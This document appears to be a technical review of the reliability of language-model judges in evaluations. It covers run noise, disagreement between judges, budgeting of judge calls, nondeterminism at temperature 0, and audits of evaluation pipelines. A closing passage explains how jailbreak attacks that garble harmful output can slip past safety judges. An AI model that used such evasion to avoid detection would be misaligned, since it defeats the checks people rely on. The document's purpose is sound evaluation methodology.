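The majority verdict from 50 trials is uncertain when a judge is nearly split between two answers. If it picks one answer 54% of the time, two-thirds of 50-trial votes will favour that answer, and the rest will tie or favour the other.

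Yagubyan recommends screening every pair with 5 to 10 trials, then running 20 to 50 on the close ones. The screening is sensible, but the extra trials are often wasted. When a judge splits 54 to 46 between two answers, even hundreds of trials would only show which one it picks slightly more often, not which is better. Such a pair can be recorded as a tie without more trials.

The separate scores also varied when the same answer was graded again, with a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so a single score is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was much smaller, at 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini.

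Many of the gaps in average score between the two answers to a question were probably real, though small, because each answer was scored 50 times, which gives the gap on a single question a standard error of about 0.12. Yagubyan calls it a paradox that the judges chose winners anyway, and notes that the scores of the two sets of answers did not differ significantly. But that test compares the two models' answers across all questions, so preferences in opposite directions cancel out.

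In a test of ten questions with both judges, changing the prompt changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases. The paper describes the two prompts as equivalent, but only one told the judge to think step by step, so they differed in more than wording. Each majority also came from only 20 trials, and some close majorities would have changed by chance.

### Self-agreement on other tasks

Verdicts can also be unstable on pairs that were not chosen for being close. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings. On SummaC, a collection of news summaries, the judges decided whether each summary was consistent with its article. On MT-Bench, they chose between two chatbots' conversations. The table gives each judge's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and its balanced accuracy on SummaC.

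| Judge | Self-agreement, SummaC | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. The flip rates that Yagubyan lists for GPT-4o mini imply a figure of about 73%. By contrast, Feng and colleagues estimated that a single verdict matches the judge's most common one at least 97% of the time. These results vary so much that developers have to measure the flip rate for their own judge and task.

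Self-agreement also depended on the criterion. When DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 scored summaries from 1 to 5, each model's repeated scores agreed well on coherence and factual consistency but poorly on fluency, possibly because most summaries written by language models are fluent. Like the ICC, alpha can be low when nearly every summary gets a similar score, even if the repeated scores are close together.

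A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the vote was more accurate than the best of the three runs. Turning sampling off (greedy decoding) lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average run, and Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that making a judge more consistent makes it less accurate. Their evidence is weak, because none of these drops is larger than the standard deviation between runs. The results are consistent with greedy decoding being about as accurate as one sampled run, and they fit the view that voting can be slightly more accurate for judges that reason before answering.

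### Run noise compared with differences between judges

Grading the same answers repeatedly with one judge does not show how much the scores depend on the choice of judge. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael et al., 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured variation between repeated gradings and variation between judges on the same scale from 0 to 1. For the repeated gradings, GPT-4o mini graded 200 outputs per task ten times, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. For the comparison between judges, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and GPT-4o mini each graded a sample of 200 outputs per measure once.

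When GPT-4o mini graded the same output repeatedly, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the measure. Across the three judges, it was 0.100 to 0.221. The standard deviation between judges was therefore two to four times that within one judge, and the variance was about 5 to 17 times as large. Dalerci and colleagues report the two-to-four figure as a ratio of variances. At temperature 1, scores would probably vary more between runs, making both ratios smaller.

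The judges differed partly in strictness. For faithfulness to the source, Mistral's scores averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o mini's 0.823. But the judges also ranked the outputs differently, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68, so adjusting each judge's average would not make them agree. Dalerci and colleagues read the cases with the largest disagreements and found that GPT-4o mini rejected an answer unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, whereas Llama accepted a reasonable inference. A clearer rubric might remove that disagreement, but grading the same answers more times would not.

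Zhu and colleagues also found large differences between newer judges. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the MT-Bench questions and judged one another's answers. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. When one randomly chosen judge did all the grading, its winner differed from the five-judge panel's winner about half the time. That rate stayed between 49% and 51% as the number of gradings per question rose from 5 to 50.

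When the judges took turns, the winner differed from the panel's winner in 20% of cases with 5 gradings per question and in 0.2% with 50. These figures measure how well the method reproduces the panel's ranking, which may be wrong. All five judges were also competitors, so the panel's average includes some self-preference.

A judge's strictness can also change between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five judges on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, a test of mental health support. Subtracting the leniency measured on one benchmark from Gemini's scores on the other would have made those scores worse.

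Messing separated more sources of variation on a safety benchmark, where three judges graded 141 answers with five prompt wordings and eight repeats. The repeats accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, while overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8%. Another 16.7% came from differences between judges that varied by answer, and 12.4% from differences between judges that varied by prompt.

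Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

In a separate test with 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, Messing averaged ratings over three judges and five prompts. This raised agreement with human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges used a five-point scale, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner instead.

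### Other ways of dividing the variance

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different providers score the question-and-answer part of 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variation in scores came from the models agreeing that some calls rated higher than others. Another 33.4% came from some models scoring higher than others overall. The remaining 32.2% came from differences between models that were specific to particular calls, and from noise between runs.

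The share of the variation in scores due to the texts ranged from 74% for sentiment to 4% for the number of specific items, such as names, dates and amounts of money, divided by the number of words. The second measure should have been mechanical, but some models' word counts were about a tenth of the true number, and others were more than double. Replacing the models' word counts with the true count raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. This supports designs in which the judge gathers the evidence and software does the arithmetic.

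Averaging the scores of all seven models produced more reliable rankings than score levels. The average met Boustanifar and Mansouri's reliability standard of 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures for ranking texts, but on only five for score levels. High confidence reported by the models was not a sign of reliable scores, since two models agreed slightly less when both reported it.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared four open judges and nine types of prompt on texts in 27 languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the type of prompt explained 1.2%. The combination of the two explained another 5.6%, because a prompt that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. Writing the instructions in the language of the text instead of English raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered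 Aya Expanse's by 0.32.

The choice of judge explained 43.8% of the variation for summaries and 0.6% for translations. With the basic prompt, but not with the other prompts, Gemma 3 gave far lower scores than the other judges, and this unusual setting had a large influence on the results.

### Why the shares cannot be compared directly

A variance component's share of the total depends on what else the study includes and on what it averages. In Zhu and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.2's answers on MT-Bench, the variance of a single score is 0.634 from the question, 0.076 from the particular answer GPT-5.2 wrote, 0.339 from the judge, and 0.564 from everything else. The judge's share is 0.339 / 1.613, or 21%. If one judge scores one answer to each of 80 questions, averaging the scores divides the other three parts by 80 but leaves the judge's part unchanged. The judge's share of the average's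 variance is then 0.339 / 0.355, or 96%.

These shares assume that the developer picks the judge at random. For a judge already chosen, the offset is a bias.

The share of score variance that comes from run noise also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In Yagubyan's study, run noise made up 44.7% of the variance of the separate scores, partly because nearly all the answers were good. If the answers had differed in quality with a standard deviation of 2 points instead of about 0.67, the same noise would have made up 8%.

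| Study | What the judges scored | Result | Where run noise appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | Answers of similar quality | 55.3% of variance between questions, 44.7% between runs | Separately |
| Dalerci and colleagues | Outputs in German | Standard deviation of 0.04–0.05 between runs, 0.10–0.22 between judges | Separately, for one judge at temperature 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Five models' answers to MT-Bench | Judge offsets are 18–29% of the variance of one score, over 94% for a one-judge average | In the remainder |
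| Messing | Safety answers, nearly all harmless | Judges are 43.8% of the variance of the average, repeats under 0.5% | Separately |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri | Earnings calls | Texts 34.4%, models 33.4%, remainder 32.2% | In the remainder |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Mostly reference texts written by people | Judge 8.7%, prompt 1.2%, combination 5.6% | In the remainder |

The last study's shares are particularly hard to generalize. Most of its texts were good by design, and many received close to the maximum score, which left little room for scores to differ between judges or prompts.

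In the two studies that measured both, scores varied more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. Yagubyan's data include a disagreement between judges that repeated grading could not resolve. On one question, GPT-4o mini chose the same answer in all 50 trials, while GPT-4.1 mini chose the other answer in 90% of its trials.

### Consistent judges that agree poorly with people

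*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models that developers can run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
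| Average size of error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average leniency | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Llama was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate. Its three scores for an answer had an average standard deviation of 0.28 points, so averaging more runs could hardly reduce its error of 27.7. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct its average but not its ranking of the answers. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than with people's scores, so agreement from a second judge would have been falsely reassuring.

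These judges are old and small, and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so the low correlations are weak evidence about current judges. The human raters also agreed unusually closely for this kind of task, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Still, even one such judge shows that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's results, by contrast, more consistent judges were also more accurate.

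Run noise does limit how well a judge can agree with people. If the noise is independent between runs,

correlation from one run = correlation from unlimited runs × √reliability

where reliability is the share of score variance that repeats from run to run. Averaging K runs raises it to K × reliability / (1 + (K − 1) × reliability). GPT-4o mini's ICC in Yagubyan's study was about 0.58, so by this formula the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.87. A judge with those figures and a correlation of 0.40 with people would rise to about 0.49. Llama 3 8B would gain almost nothing, since its scores already repeat.

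### How to spend 1,000 calls

Suppose a developer has a budget for 1,000 judge calls and wants one system's average score on a ten-point scale. Suppose also that the item spread is 1.0 and the run noise 0.6, as Yagubyan found, and that the offsets of the five available judges have a standard deviation of 0.6, near the low end of what Zhu and colleagues found on MT-Bench. The variance formula for a benchmark average gives the figures below. The last column shows how far the developer's estimate typically falls from the average score all five judges would give.

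| Design | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, one judge, one grading each | 0.037 | 0.60 |
| 200 answers, one judge, five gradings each | 0.073 | 0.60 |
| 200 answers, all five judges, one grading each | 0.073 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 answers, five judges taking turns | 0.037 | 0.04 |

Adding judges takes priority over adding answers because it reduces the largest error. Two judges drawn from the five would cut the typical offset from 0.60 to 0.37, and three would cut it to 0.24. This priority assumes that the judges are about equally good and cost about the same. Adding Llama 3.1 70B to a panel with Qwen3 32B would be a poor choice on SummaC, where Llama's accuracy was 59% and Qwen's was 79%.

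The priorities change when the developer compares two systems on the same questions. The same judge should grade both answers to a question so that its general strictness cancels out, but different judges can grade different questions. If the two systems' item scores correlate at 0.9, the gap between the systems has a standard error of 0.043 with 500 questions and one grading per answer, and 0.059 with 100 questions and five gradings per answer. Adding questions therefore still reduces the error more than repeating gradings, but if only 100 questions exist, repeated grading is worthwhile because a single grading per answer would give a standard error of 0.096.

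New questions also cost money to write and answer. Let c be the cost of obtaining one more answer, measured in judge calls. Each answer graded K times then costs c + K, so a budget of B calls pays for B / (c + K) answers, and

variance of the average = (c + K) × (item variance + run variance / K) / B

This is smallest when

K = √(c × run variance / item variance)

For a single system's average, the ratio of variances is 0.36. If a new answer costs as much as four judge calls, K is 1.2, so the developer should grade each answer once. In a paired comparison, most of the item variance cancels, which raises the ratio to 3.6 and K to 3.8, or about four gradings per answer. If each answer comes from a long agent run that costs as much as 100 judge calls, the best number of gradings is 6 for a single system's average and 19 for a paired comparison. Those gradings should still come from different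 judges where possible.

Decisions about individual answers need a different plan. With 250 pairs, the developer could judge each pair once in each order, using 500 calls. If 75 pairs get conflicting verdicts, the other 500 calls are enough for six more verdicts on each, preferably from other judges. Pairs that remain close can count as ties. Having judges take turns is unsuitable for scoring answers separately, because an answer's score would depend on which judge graded it.

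The variances in these examples will be wrong for many tasks, so some of the calls should go to a pilot that estimates them. Five judges grading the same 20 answers twice takes 200 calls and gives rough estimates of run noise, judge offsets and item spread. If the judges then take turns grading new answers with the other 800 calls, the standard error is 0.041, compared with 0.037 if all 1,000 calls go to new answers. The pilot can't detect leniency that all five judges share, so people also need to grade some of the answers.

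## Audits of judges in working evaluation systems

Unlike the experiments described so far, working evaluation software doesn't always set its judge's decoding parameters deliberately. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, audited aisev, the Japan AI Safety Institute's open-source safety evaluation tool, whose judge gives pass or fail verdicts. The code called the judge without specifying a temperature or random seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0.

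### Verdicts that changed between identical runs

Over 20 identical runs, the judge sometimes passed and sometimes failed borderline answers. For the least stable items, disagreement reached about 50%, so the verdict from a single run was effectively random.

Tamba then tested whether other settings would fix this, using 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Temperature 0 reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. One or two of seven borderline items varied even with top-k set to 1, which forces greedy decoding by restricting the choice at each step to the most probable token.

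Because these seven items were borderline, the result doesn't show how often verdicts change across a whole safety test, where most answers may be clear passes or failures. But a few unstable items can change the outcome when a model's release depends on meeting a threshold. Suppose a model must pass 95 of 100 tests. The judge always passes 93 of its answers, always fails two, and passes each of the other five half the time. The model then misses the threshold in 19% of runs, although its answers are the same every time.

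Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report how often the judge's verdict changes between runs on the same input, alongside the scores. Measuring this takes repeated runs, and rare changes are easy to miss. If a judge gives the less common verdict in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will all give the same verdict.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest logit, so identical logits always produce identical text. But the logits can differ slightly between calls, even when the prompt is the same.

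The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders on a real computer produced 102 different totals.

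Rounding alone would not make results vary if the computer always added the numbers in the same order, but it doesn't. The calculations that generate text normally include no step that depends on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first, and a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that the unpredictable order in which cores finish, a common explanation for the changing order of addition, is mostly not the cause in language models.

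The same prompt can produce slightly different logits at different times, mainly because batch size varies. A server processes requests from several users together, as a batch. To keep all the cores busy, its software may split long sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a developer can't control.

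Most of these differences have no effect, because one token usually has a much higher logit than the others. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose a judge is describing the fridge error in the bread answer, and the logit for "minor" is 12.001 while the logit for "serious" is 12.000. A rounding difference of 0.002 can reverse the order. The judge then continues from a different word and may give a 3 instead of a 4. Top-k can't prevent this, because the most probable token has changed.

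To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3 235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per response. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant GPU routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

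A judge can word its reasoning differently and still reach the same verdict, so 80 different texts don't imply 80 different judgments. But *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of judges that compare the safety of two responses, found that some judges' preferences changed between runs at temperature 0. The paper suggests that this may be harmless, because slight numerical noise can change a preference only if the judge rates the two responses almost equally. It recommends repeating the runs and averaging the results.

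That argument works best for a judge that votes immediately. If the judge reasons first, the near-tie may be between two words early in its reasoning, as in the fridge example, and the judge may be almost certain of its verdict by the end. A changed verdict then shows that the judge's reasoning is sensitive to small differences, not necessarily that the two responses are equally good.

Long reasoning also gives small numerical differences more chances to grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 using greedy decoding with different GPU counts, GPU types and batch sizes. The model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens. The study measured a model's own answers, but a judge that reasons at similar length would probably have the same problem.

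### Removing the variation on one's own hardware

A developer who runs an open model can remove the batch effect with routines like those of Thinking Machines Lab, but the model then takes longer to produce responses. In one test, a server running Qwen3 8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses with its usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed-order versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another program for serving models.

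Even then, the output may change on a different GPU or software version. Identical output helps developers find software faults and check someone else's results, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate.

### Model updates behind the same name

A judge's scores can also change because the model itself changes. Singh warns that the model behind a hosted service can change while its name stays the same. Such an update would shift scores between dates and could move them all in the same direction, whereas batch effects can alter a verdict from one minute to the next.

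Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a particular model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can avoid aliases by using the specific model's name, preferably one that includes a date. But providers eventually retire dated versions. OpenAI will shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, after which nobody will be able to rerun an evaluation that used it as the judge.

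Regrading a fixed set of saved answers can reveal an update that the provider didn't announce. Suppose a developer has 50 saved answers and grades each one once a month, and the judge's run noise is 0.6 points. If run noise is the only source of change, the monthly change in the average score has a standard error of 0.12 points. A shift of 0.3 points would then be strong evidence that something about the judge had changed, although it wouldn't show what.

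### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Many developers can't follow the usual advice to set temperature to 0. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the temperature setting from any request in which the model reasons before answering, which two of the models it covers always do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error.

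| Model | Temperature setting | Can reasoning be turned off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Developer must remove it | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Usable only with reasoning off | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Developer should leave it out, as some values cause an error | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | No effect and no error | Yes |

The problem in the last row is the easiest to miss because OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 and completes the request anyway. A developer could therefore report "temperature 0" in a methods section when the setting had no effect. In contrast, the Japan AISI tool's code omitted a setting that would have worked.

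Anthropic introduced this restriction in stages. In 2025, it explained that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted either temperature or top-p, but no longer both in one request. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting at all, which rules out the audit's partial remedy for those models.

Losing the temperature setting probably has little effect on accuracy, because changing it within the normal range barely affected judges' agreement with people in the experiments. Losing token probabilities may matter more. OpenAI also tells developers to stop requesting them when the model reasons first. Without them, a designer can't compute a probability-weighted score from a single call and has to estimate it by grading the same answer several times.

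### Settings that a designer can still fix

Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, is now one of the main settings available to developers. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes a similar setting, called thinking level, that Google introduced with Gemini 3. Designers of LLM judges should set reasoning effort explicitly, because the default can change from one model to the next. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default is medium on that model but was high on Claude Opus 5. It is high on Claude Fable 5.2. A developer who moved a judge from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 without setting the effort would therefore also lower it.

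Two models explicitly set to the same effort level can still do different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level. A developer who switches between them should test both judges on the same human-graded answers before comparing new scores with old ones.

The limit on output tokens can also affect results, because on Fable 5.2 it covers both reasoning and visible text. If the limit is too low, the judge can use it all on reasoning and stop before writing a verdict. Answers that are hard to grade probably need more reasoning, so they would be the most likely to go ungraded. If the software then leaves them out of the average, as Inspect does with unreadable verdicts, the score will mostly reflect the easier ones.

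Some developers get a verdict in a fixed format by forcing the model to call a tool with a field for the score. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject forced tool calls, but developers can usually specify the format of the answer directly, which should prevent most unreadable verdicts.

The designer still fully controls the prompt and the number of repeats, and repeats aren't necessarily expensive. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, or half that when Anthropic processes requests in bulk. If the judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,500 per grading, including its reasoning, each grading costs 2.1 cents at the bulk price. Grading 1,000 answers five times each would then cost about $105.

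### The cybersecurity benchmark audit

The rest of the evaluation software can distort answers before they reach the judge, so fixing the judge's settings may not be enough. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. They divided each benchmark into five stages: dataset, prompt, response generation, answer extraction and scoring, and final score calculation. They found 15 recurring problems, with at least two at every stage.

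One of the worst problems came from how RedSage-Bench collected answers, not from how it judged them. It stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 35B begins with reasoning that contains line breaks, so the software cut it off before it answered and recorded an empty response. Letting the model finish and then removing its reasoning raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

Answer extraction also caused large errors. When Berriche and colleagues applied different extraction rules to the same responses, one model's score changed by as much as 79.7 points, though the median change among the eight affected models was only 1.3 points. Changing which responses counted in the denominator changed a score by up to 99.8 points.

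To score the benchmarks in the same way, Berriche and colleagues built their own evaluation software with a single LLM judge. The judge extracts a model's answer and marks it right or wrong, and the judge model, prompt and temperature stay the same throughout. Unlike an exact text match, the judge can accept a different name for the same thing, such as "Cozy Bear" when the official answer to a question about a hacking group is "APT29".

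With this software, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Inconsistent scoring had also made similar tests produce different rankings. In two pairs of closely related tasks from different benchmarks, the model rankings correlated at only 0.29 and 0.24 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.29 means that about 65% of model pairs are in the same order on both tasks. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in partial credit and in the treatment of alternative names.

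Using a fixed judge makes scores from different benchmarks easier to compare, but any bias in the judge affects all of them. The scores also depend on the benchmarks' official answers. Berriche and colleagues used disagreement between models to flag suspect answers, and an automated checker with web search examined 998 of them and confirmed 238 (23.8%) as wrong. The error rate across all the benchmarks is probably much lower, because the checker examined only flagged answers.

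### Why audits often cannot identify a cause

An auditor can isolate the effect of a stage that comes after the models respond by saving their responses and scoring them again with one rule changed. Berriche and colleagues did this for choices such as the extraction rule. If a fixed program does the scoring, the rule change accounts for the whole difference in scores. An LLM judge's scores may also vary from run to run, so the auditor has to repeat the grading under both rules to separate that noise from the effect of the rule.

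Changes to an earlier stage, such as the prompt, require new responses, some of which would have differed even without the change. The shifts in ranking under the common software are even harder to explain, because the software standardises up to nine settings at once. The shifts show that the ranking depends on the software, but not how much each setting or the judge contributed.

In Tamba's comparison, lowering the temperature made verdicts on borderline items more stable, but some items still flipped. The comparison can't show why. Batch effects are a likely reason, but a customer of a commercial model can't see the batch size or the hardware behind each call. Thinking Machines Lab could identify the cause in its own test because it ran the server and changed only the GPU routines.

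The flips could have led someone who relied on a single run to make a wrong decision, but they don't show that this happened to Japan AISI or anyone else. They also don't show which verdicts were correct.

### Judge designs in published evaluations

Published evaluations differ in what the judge is given and what it must write. The table compares Inspect's default judge with the judges in the cybersecurity software and in AgentJudgeBench, Verma and colleagues' test of tool-calling plans.

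| Judge | What it sees | What it returns | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect's default judge | Question, answer and grading criterion | Reasoning, then a grade | UK AISI recommends temperature 0 |
| Cybersecurity software | Model's response and official answer | Extracted answer and a right-or-wrong grade | One fixed temperature |
| AgentJudgeBench | Request, available tools and planned calls, with or without the correct sequence | Four scores with a one-sentence reason for each, and an overall assessment | Same settings for every judge in the main comparison |

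None of the three requires as much evidence as RULERS, which requires quotations that are then checked. The cybersecurity judge comes closest to having a separate extraction step, but it only has to find a short answer. AgentJudgeBench requires a one-sentence reason, which leaves little room for evidence. The reasoning that Inspect prompts for can contain evidence, but a person has to check whether it supports the grade.

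The prompt in AgentJudgeBench doesn't include the name of the model that wrote the plan, which amounts to blinding. Inspect's standard inputs don't include a name either. But by default, Inspect has a model grade its own answers, and hiding names probably won't remove self-preference in that case, as in the medical experiment.

Evaluations often report much less about the judge's reliability than about the systems it grades. Verma and colleagues found that earlier tool-calling benchmarks typically give a single figure for the judge's reliability, based on a small sample. ToolLLM, for example, reports 87.1% agreement between its judge and people, and GeoBenchX reports 88–96% for a panel of three judges. One overall figure can't show whether the judge fails on hard requests or when it isn't given a correct answer.

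The choice of standard can also change which judge looks best. When the judges in AgentJudgeBench could see the correct sequence, QwQ 32B agreed most closely with the program's scores, but GPT-OSS 120B agreed most closely with human annotators. The judges agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of about 0.42).

Testing how much a judge's scores vary doesn't take many calls. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), which studies models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, reports a test in which the judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures, or 450 calls in all. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The rank correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended levels was about 0.88 at all three temperatures.

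That stable correlation is limited evidence of the judge's reliability, because the test averaged five scores per response and used only three widely spaced levels, −3, 0 and +3. Averaging reduced a standard deviation of 1.01 to a standard error of 0.45. A single score at temperature 1 would be much less reliable for ranking responses one level apart. A developer should therefore test the judge on responses as close in quality as those it will have to separate, with the same number of scores per response as it will use in practice.

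Human labels can mislead in the same way if they come from easier or more ordinary answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* audits judges that measure how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Using 6,642 human-verified labels, it finds that the usual ways of validating these judges don't account for differences in the tested models' styles, in how attacks distort the output, or in how ambiguous the scenarios are.

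This makes it risky to use one error rate for every system, as with the statistical corrections for pass rates. Suppose a judge detects 95% of harmful responses written in ordinary prose but only 70% of those that an attack has turned into broken or coded text. If an attack produces harmful responses in 40% of attempts, all of them garbled, the judge will detect harm in only 28% of attempts. An attack that produces harmful responses in ordinary prose in 30% of attempts would look stronger, because the judge would detect harm in 28.5%. To avoid this error, the developer needs human labels for responses to each type of attack.
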